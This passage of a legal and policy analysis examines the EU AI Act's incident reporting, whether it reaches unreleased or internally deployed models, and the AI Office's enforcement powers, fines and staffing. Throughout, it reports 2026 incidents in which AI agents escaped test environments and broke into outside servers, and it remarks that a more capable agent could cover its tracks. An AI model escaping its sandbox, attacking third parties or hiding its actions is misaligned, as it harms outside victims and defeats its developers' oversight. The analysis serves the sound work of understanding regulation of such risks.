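The ninth commitment requires a company to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It does not require the company to publish anything, warn other developers or tell the victim. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of an attack could help others repeat it. But secrecy can also keep other developers from learning that they should check for similar incidents. Anthropic apparently searched its old test runs because OpenAI's case had become public. A confidential report to the AI Office would not have prompted that search unless the office had passed on the warning.

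GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were attacked and the AI firms' own announcements. It also notes that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation. The investigations after the Hugging Face incident were voluntary and limited. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. California's reporting law did not help either, because officials there said the incident fell below the state's threshold.

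A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. The Code requires signatories to look beyond their own logs, for example at police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for outsiders to contact them. Even so, Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI had said anything publicly, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it went looking. So far, damage to others has helped bring incidents to light, but a more capable agent that covered its tracks would leave victims with less evidence to find.

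The AI Office can also learn of incidents in other ways. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and other insiders can report a developer anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission about its provider. The general complaints tool does not cover breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. An organisation like Ruby Central, which does not work for OpenAI and may not build on its models, can write to the AI Office, but none of these channels is meant for victims of an attack.

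## Whether the law reaches models that have not been released

The break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing their models, so it is uncertain how far the Act applied. Most of a provider's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and a model that its developer has only trained, tested or used in-house has no customers.

Some of the gravest risks arise before a model is released. A thief can copy a model's parameters while it is still in training, and an agent can escape its test environment. Developers also use new models inside the company before release, which researchers call internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Pistillo focuses mostly on companies that use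 their best model to design and train the next one, because abilities could then grow faster than people can check or control the results.

California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The AI Act has no equally explicit rule, so whether it covers unreleased models depends on how several of its provisions interact.

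### What the Act's wording covers

Article 2(1) determines who is subject to the Act. For AI systems, either placing the system on the market or putting it into service is enough. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

Article 3 defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the EU market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's "own use in the Union". A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool and uses it in its Frankfurt office has therefore put a system into service, even if it never sells a copy. Article 2(1) does not directly apply the rule on putting into service to models.

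The definition of a general-purpose AI model adds to the difficulty because it excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read literally, the definition means that a model in training is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models, and their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development activity before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

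Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition fits poorly when an agent breaks out of a simulated environment, because the agent has reached the real world but nobody planned a trial there.

Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, contains four statements that bear on the problem:

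- The duties for models apply once the provider has placed the model on the market.
- A model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service.
- The duties do not apply to a provider's own model in purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

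The last statement seems to deny the most capable models the benefit of the third. But a recital cannot override the articles, and Article 2(1) still requires someone to have placed the model on the market.

### The Commission's view that duties start with training

The Commission says the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk covers models before they are released. In September 2026 it told Soares that the duty applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text.

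The Code of Practice has the same starting point. Its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Act also gives this view some support, because a provider may have to notify the Commission months before its model is finished. That rule would be hard to explain if the Act did not apply at all before release.

Article 2(8) excludes development activity before a model's release, and pre-training looks like development activity. One way to reconcile this with duties that begin during training is to treat release as the event that makes earlier conduct count. A company that starts training in March and releases its model in September would then have to show that it had managed the risks since March, but the Commission could hold it responsible for those six months only after the release. This reading would not cover a model that never leaves the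 company.

### Apollo Research's argument, step by step

Pistillo begins with AI systems, because the Act covers more events for them. There are four possible routes.

The first is putting into service. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making available, as in other EU product laws. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. A developer that gives a system to staff in its EU offices has therefore supplied it for its own use in the Union, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

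The second route interprets "placing on the market" broadly. The Commission's general guide to product rules defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On that basis, giving staff a system for their work could count as placing it on the market. Pistillo admits that this reading may not match the natural meaning of the phrase and would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

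The third route covers deployers in the EU, which can include a developer that uses its own system there. The fourth applies to companies elsewhere if the output of their system "is used in the Union". For example, an AI agent in California might produce research results that the company's staff in the EU then use.

All four routes apply to systems, while the duties on systemic risk fall on providers of models. Pistillo links the two through recital 97. A model can do little work on its own, so a developer that wants it to write code or run experiments has to connect it to tools, data and computing power, which makes it part of a system. If the company puts that system into service for its own staff, recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply.

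Pistillo adds that excluding unreleased models would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of weak, specialised AI but not its internal use of a powerful general-purpose model. This is a fair point about the law's purpose, though Pistillo acknowledges that legislators may have meant to regulate general-purpose models more lightly.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) narrowly because it uses the words "specifically" and "sole". Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, which remains subject to the Act once the system enters service. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while research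 for products can include pilot plants and full-scale production.

For AI, this suggests looking at the scale and purpose of the work. Researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave to study the fault, and this would count as scientific research. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product research. The table classifies several activities according to Pistillo's reading.

| Activity | Position under the Act |
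|---|---|
| Planning experiments and designing a training run | Outside |
| Training a model that nobody yet uses for work | Outside, though perhaps not every stage |
| Studying a faulty model built only for that purpose | Outside |
| Using a model that is not part of any system | Outside until release |
| Giving an AI assistant to staff in the EU | Inside |
| Using an agent in the EU to improve the company's training methods | Inside |
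| Sending research output from an agent abroad to staff in the EU | Inside |

Pistillo questions several of these boundaries. Scientific projects can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and the EU's data protection law does not limit scientific research by scale. Purpose is also an unclear guide, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. It is also unclear how the law applies when a company builds a system purely for science around a model that it trained for all purposes.

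Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, places pre-training and later training outside the Act. In the memorandum itself, however, Pistillo allows that Article 2(8) may exempt only some of these activities. Either way, the Commission's period of coverage is longer than Apollo Research's, because it starts at pre-training rather than at the first internal use.

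The argument is weakest where it relies on recital 97 to extend its reasoning from systems to models. The recital says the duties should not apply to some models used for purely internal processes, which counts against the argument, and Pistillo quotes this only in a footnote. But the recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This largely answers the objection for those models, so the argument is strongest for the models that matter most to frontier risk. The duties probably do not apply to an ordinary general-purpose model that a company uses to sort its own files.

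### The contrary reading from product law

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He considers it a stretch to say that a developer put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test, and he thinks the law's drafters never foresaw such escapes.

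Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around events such as placing a product on the market or putting it into service. Product law is little concerned with prototypes in a manufacturer's workshop. Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, and says using them there "raises complex interpretive questions".

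Product law usually works because prototypes stay in the workshop, but an AI agent with internet access can harm outsiders before anyone has sold it. That is a good reason to regulate testing, but it does not show that legislators did so in 2024. Scannell's reading is persuasive for a model that nobody has used outside an evaluation, but weaker for one that hundreds of employees use every day, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes "own use".

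Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares in September that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. It can obtain access to models, run evaluations, require safeguards and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models. But he said the Office lacked political backing, resources and expertise.

Benifei is also one of four lawmakers who want new legislation. Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* names the others as Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Michael McNamara, and reports that the group called for an AI Liability Act to help victims claim compensation. The group argues that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. That argument is compatible with Benifei's first remark if the remark concerned models on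 the market, and he did describe the power to restrict and recall as covering models "placed on the EU market". His confidence in the AI Office's powers is therefore poor evidence that they reach unreleased models.

### A model used only by its developer in the EU

Suppose a company in Paris trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and never sells it. The company's engineers use the model to write code and run experiments for its next product.

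Under Pistillo's argument, the Act applies from the day the engineers start working with the model. The company has supplied a system for its own use in the Union, and recital 97 treats the model inside that system as placed on the market. Article 2(6) does not exempt the company because the research is for a product. On the product-law reading, no model has reached the market, so the duties on systemic risk never begin.

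Pistillo's reading seems the better one. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, although they presumably mean the processes described in recital 97, which are essential or affect people's rights. A court would still have to accept that a model can be on the market when no outsider can obtain it.

The law would apply more clearly if the company also used its model to rank its own job applicants. A company that puts a high-risk system into service must meet the Act's requirements even if it has not released the system, so from December 2027 this company would have to meet those for recruitment tools. It would then have a firmer legal duty to test the model for bias in hiring than to test whether it can help build a weapon.

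### A model used only by its developer abroad

If the company, its computers and all its staff were in California instead, and no EU resident used the model or its output, none of the four routes would apply. The Commission would have no clear basis for demanding even a risk assessment, although a catastrophe that began in California could still spread to Europe.

If the company sends the model's research results to a team in Dublin, the fourth route applies because it covers output used in the EU. That route brings the system's provider under the Act, but it is doubtful whether it also brings in the model. The company put the system into service in California, and the Act's definition of putting into service refers to own use in the Union. Pistillo concedes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear.

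"Output" can also be read very broadly. If an internal agent writes part of a program that millions of Europeans later install, all of them are arguably using its output, but a court might hesitate to apply the Act to every coding tool behind imported software. The case for applying the Act would be stronger if the company used its unreleased model to generate training text for a smaller model that it sells in the EU. That use seems essential to providing a product to others, so recital 97's statement on purely internal use would not cover it.

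### An unreleased successor to a model on sale in the EU

The most common case is a company that already sells one model in the EU and is working on the next. If the company makes the new version by further training the same pre-trained model, the Commission considers it a later stage in the life of a model already on the market. The company's duties would then continue without a break, and it could not call the new version a prototype.

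A successor with its own pre-training run is a harder case. Suppose the run begins on 1 February, staff in the company's EU office start using the model in their work on 1 June, and customers get it on 1 December. On the Commission's view, the company has to manage systemic risk from February. On Pistillo's argument, the Act covers the model from June, and on the strict product-law reading, it does not apply until December. The earliest and latest of these dates are ten months apart, and during that time the model may be the most capable in the world.

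Pistillo separates this case from the general question of internal deployment, because the Act can impose duties for the period before a covered model is released. The company might still claim in March that it has not decided whether to sell the successor in the EU. If a regulator has to accept that claim, the company can postpone its duties by leaving its plans undecided.

The AI Office can also get information from the company's Model Report for the model already on sale. Under the Code, this report must describe how the company uses that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and any plans to use other AI in developing it further. The AI Office may therefore learn that a successor is coming before it can be certain that the company has any duties regarding it.

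### The first enforcement test

The question became practical when the AI Office investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Constantin, one of the topics was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

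The Commission's public statements are not entirely consistent. In September its position was that duties begin with pre-training. In October its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, The New Indian Express reports. According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

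The statements are consistent if the Commission thinks that duties apply from pre-training but will enforce them only when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable policy for a small office, but it needs more legal support, because Article 2 does not mention an escape or an effect on the market. The closest wording covers output used in the EU, and it would be odd to say that Hugging Face "used" the output of an agent that was breaking into its servers.

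If the Act applies only once a model escapes, the developer has no duty under it to build a secure test environment beforehand. The Commission could then demand a report and a repair, but it could hardly punish the lack of precautions that led to the escape. To do that, it would have to make the broader claim that duties apply throughout development, which Scannell rejects.

Whether the law applies may also depend on the incident's effects in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU. OpenAI could cite Hugging Face's finding that other customers' models and data were unaffected, and the Commission would have to decide how much effect on the EU market is enough.

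OpenAI's case could be settled on narrower grounds if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU. Even Pistillo's argument might not cover the unreleased model that took part in the attack, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before internal deployment. The exemption could depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using that model for ordinary work.

### What a court or new guidelines would have to decide

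The Commission could revise its guidelines fairly quickly, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer. It might get the chance if a company challenged an enforcement decision. Either would need to settle several points:

- whether a model in training is a general-purpose AI model in law, and whether that depends on a plan to sell it in the EU;
- whether a developer places a model on the market by giving it to its own staff;
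- when testing ends and use begins, if employees work with a model that researchers are still evaluating;
- whether AI research that improves future products can count as scientific;
- what connection with the EU is enough when a developer keeps its model abroad.

New guidelines could help most with the second and third points. The Commission could state, for example, that testing ends when a model first does work that the company would otherwise pay someone to do. Developers would at least know when the Commission expected them to start complying.

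Guidelines can do much less about a model that its developer keeps in California, because they cannot extend the Act beyond its wording. Legislators would have to add internal use to Article 2 to cover that model before it harms anyone in Europe. They would also have to decide whether selling any other model in the EU is enough to bring a developer's whole laboratory under the Act.

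## How the AI Office investigates and punishes

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through the AI Office. *Article 88* of the Act gives this power to the Commission alone, although national regulators can ask the Commission to use it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees the single enforcer as an advantage over the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce unevenly and often slowly.

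For now the powers matter mainly for newer models, because those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

An investigation can start with a complaint, a tip from an insider or the AI Office's own monitoring. According to Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), this monitoring can include checking whether signatories follow the Code of Practice.

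An investigation can also start with the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). An alert needs a simple majority of the members (Springlex, 2025), so at least 31 have to agree, which may be slow in an emergency. The Commission does not have to act on an alert.

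The panel does not appear to have issued one by early December, but it has discussed the break-ins of 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, convened it on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she listed cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models.

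### Requests for information

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can demand the documentation a provider must keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the experts need the information for their own work.

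A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. This gives it a reason to check the answers, though it still cannot provide information it does not have.

### Testing the model itself

The AI Office can also evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the Office wants to check a provider's compliance and the information it has requested is not enough. The Office can also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for example after an alert, even if it has not first requested information.

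The Act mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, goes much further by letting the Commission ask for the model's parameters, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

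An evaluator who has a model's parameters can train away its refusals and test for capabilities they would otherwise hide. The logging rule presumably stops a company from collecting the test questions and training its next model to pass the test.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as very thin, and many of them have probably worked for a developer recently. The Commission must consider such contracts, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert, which seems a sensible compromise while the pool is so small.

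### From a safety measure to a recall

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to do any of three things where this is "necessary and appropriate":

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
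- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it could cause problems. If a company's answers show that it protects its model's parameters poorly, in breach of Article 55, the Commission cannot use the first item to require better security. It must evaluate the model before it can use the second item, and testing a model reveals little about who has physical access to the servers. It could still fine the company or restrict the model under the third item.

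The third item has no condition of its own, so on paper the Commission needs less evidence to demand a recall than to demand a better filter. A court would probably still expect strong reasons for a recall. A recall would do little once thousands of people had downloaded the model's parameters.

Before any of this, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" under the Act. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Binding commitments could produce safeguards without years of litigation if they are specific enough to check.

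The implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can block a model's release if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds, on an initial assessment, that the provider has infringed the Act. It therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer appeared to have followed every rule.

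The legal basis for interim measures may be weak. The Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fining procedures, but Article 93 does not mention interim orders. If such an order blocked a company's launch, the company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislators never granted. No court has considered the question.

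### The maximum fine and the price of waiting

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused access to a model, or ignored a measure under Article 93.

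Some sources give other figures for the maximum fine. Reuters has mentioned 7%, which is the Act's maximum for banned practices. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% to all four grounds. The maximum under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is 6%.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is

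0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

or about 11 days' turnover. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Whether €600 million deters a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rules. Suppose its next model will add €5 billion a year in sales, and 40% of that is left after running costs. The company then makes €2 billion a year from the model, or about €5.5 million a day. If it skips four weeks of safety testing to release the model sooner, it gains about €153 million. The maximum fine is nearly four times as large, but the company may not expect to pay it. If it cared only about money and feared no other consequences, it would skip the tests whenever it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below about one in four. If it expected any fine to be half the maximum, that threshold would rise to about one in two.

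These numbers are invented. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the harm itself, and it assumes that the company loses the four weeks of sales for good. But it suggests that the fine can deter a rushed release only if companies think the AI Office will probably notice.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that corrective orders would probably outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until it complied could do more damage than a fine. In the example, if a quarter of the new model's sales were in the EU, withdrawing it there would cost the company about €42 million a month, so the losses would take over 14 months to match the maximum fine. Weijdema's point is therefore stronger if the order affects a company's main product, or if actual fines stay far below the maximum.

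It is also unclear what happens if a company pays the fine and keeps selling the model. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, but it grants only the power to impose fines.

### The provider's rights of defence

Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under strict confidentiality terms, except for material such as the Commission's internal papers.

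Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) adds the safeguards of the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, an authority must give reasons for any measure it takes and normally hear the company first.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under a code of practice. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

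### The wider remit since July 2026

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a second job. The European Commission's *Article 75* makes it the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside, such as ChatGPT, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep several kinds of system even when one company made both parts:

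- AI in products that EU safety law covers;
- AI in critical infrastructure;
- certain systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions;
- AI for the administration of justice.

If a national authority suspects that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must answer within four months. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information on the underlying model can ask the Office to obtain that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

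The AI Office's powers over systems are in some ways stronger than those over models. According to Mondaq, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people about an AI system. Articles 91 to 93 include no such power for a model. *Article 75c*, another addition from July, also expressly provides for periodic penalty payments. The Office could therefore inspect a developer's premises over its chatbot, but would have to make a written request about a far more powerful model the developer is still testing. An inspection over the chatbot might well turn up evidence about the model too.

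### The first requests, August to December 2026

Sources disagree on when the first formal requests went out: Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for the first batch, because on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported a Commission spokesman's comments on the requests.

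The spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received the requests. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Virkkunen later said about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety, and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients for the copyright requests alone, but the Commission's two figures roughly agree with each other and seem more reliable.

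The safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The AI Office enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The other requests went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

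Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, as Mondaq notes, but Article 91 requires providers of models to answer.

On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, a request for information can produce only an incomplete account, and the AI Office may need to examine the logs or the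 models itself.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported that the position was unchanged on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

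Reports in October that the EU was "investigating" the two companies were therefore only loosely accurate. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission opens formal proceedings to prepare a possible fine. It can request information, evaluate a model and demand measures without opening proceedings. It can also close proceedings without a fine and reopen them later, for example if the company misled it or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

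Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would put the disputed research exemption at the centre of its first case.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

A Commission official said in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Agence Europe had earlier reported 40 safety staff out of 140, so the safety team had not grown as enforcement approached. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

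If the whole safety team worked only on the 10 or so most advanced developers, each would get about four people. Those four would have to read the developer's reports, judge its tests, follow up incidents and perhaps run an evaluation, and it might release several models a year. The team presumably has other work as well.

The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The safety and compliance teams had 72 people between them in July and would have 110 if they got all 38 new posts. The 110 and the 160 may not cover exactly the same jobs, and Pour Demain's figure is an estimate for work nobody has done before. Still, a gap of at least 50 people is large, and the extra work on AI systems makes it larger.

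The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's work on cyber risk, and the scientific panel and outside evaluators can provide skills that the AI Office lacks. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. But outsiders cannot decide whether a company has broken the law, and the Office needs staff who understand each evaluation well enough to defend it in court.

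### Early penalties or patient dialogue

In a letter sent before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and to look at biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible warning.

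Christoph finds some support for acting early in how the Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act. That law's duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by other cases. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they changed how seriously platforms took the rules. If that is right, prompt investigation may matter more than prompt punishment, though the Commission had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases when it took on the platforms.

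WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and plans to use formal powers where these talks fail to resolve its concerns. This is reasonable, because engineers may explain a problem more freely in a technical meeting than in a letter that their lawyers have edited, and a small office cannot litigate everything. Also, if it lost its first big case over unreleased models, other developers would have a judgment to cite.

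Dialogue works less well once a company expects no penalties. The AI Office spent a year in informal talks before it could fine anyone. It would make sense for the Office to keep discussing hard questions, such as how to measure the risk of manipulation, while punishing clear failures early. A false or missing answer to a formal request is the obvious failure to start with, because the Commission could prove it from the correspondence without first establishing how dangerous the model is.

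### Pressure from Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings over the break-ins to raise tensions further.

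The Commission can answer that it also questioned European and Chinese companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most serious incidents themselves. The Google fine, which exceeds the €600 million in the example above, suggests that American threats do not always stop it from fining American companies. The threats could still affect the timing or size of a penalty. There is no public evidence so far that they have delayed the AI cases, and the legal doubts about unreleased models would be enough reason for the Commission to move slowly.

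## How European standards are written and what legal force they have

For high-risk systems, much of what authorities will enforce depends on harmonised standards. So far only one of these, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has legal force. It appeared in the Official Journal nearly three and a half years after the Commission first asked for it.

### One standard from request to Official Journal

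The Commission made its first request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed that request and replaced it with M/613 to match the final law, although CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment. Under M/613, every standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's articles and names any relevant requirement the standard leaves out.

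CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Small Business Standards, an association for small firms, leads the working group responsible for quality management. The European Commission says seven of its officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early but do not draft or vote.

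The October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, defines quality as compliance with the Act, while ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft, a provider must write a compliance strategy and have procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, software changes, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect.

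That draft went out for public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then voted. CEN's members come from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The Commission then had to check the text against the Act and its own request. It often pays outside consultants to do this, but for the AI standards it chose to use its own staff. They check, among other things, whether the wording is clear and whether others could reproduce the tests. The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, so if a standard falls short, its main power is to refuse to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

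The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October. CEN and CENELEC had already been selling the finished standard for some weeks, but following it gave a company no legal advantage until the reference appeared.

### What the presumption gives a provider

A provider that follows EN 18286 benefits from a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an inspector doubts that the maker of the CV-sorting tool has an adequate procedure for approving software changes. The company has to show that its procedure satisfies Article 17 unless it followed the standard, in which case the inspector has to show that the procedure falls short.

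Bisconti and Galisai (2026) say in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the practical benefit of following a standard is not having to defend a method of one's own in detail. For now, this mostly helps providers prepare, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

An authority can still prove a breach by a manufacturer that relies on such standards. The Commission therefore overstated their effect when it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant". The presumption also applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 covers the company's procedures, so it gives the CV tool's maker no presumption that the tool is accurate or that its training data are representative.

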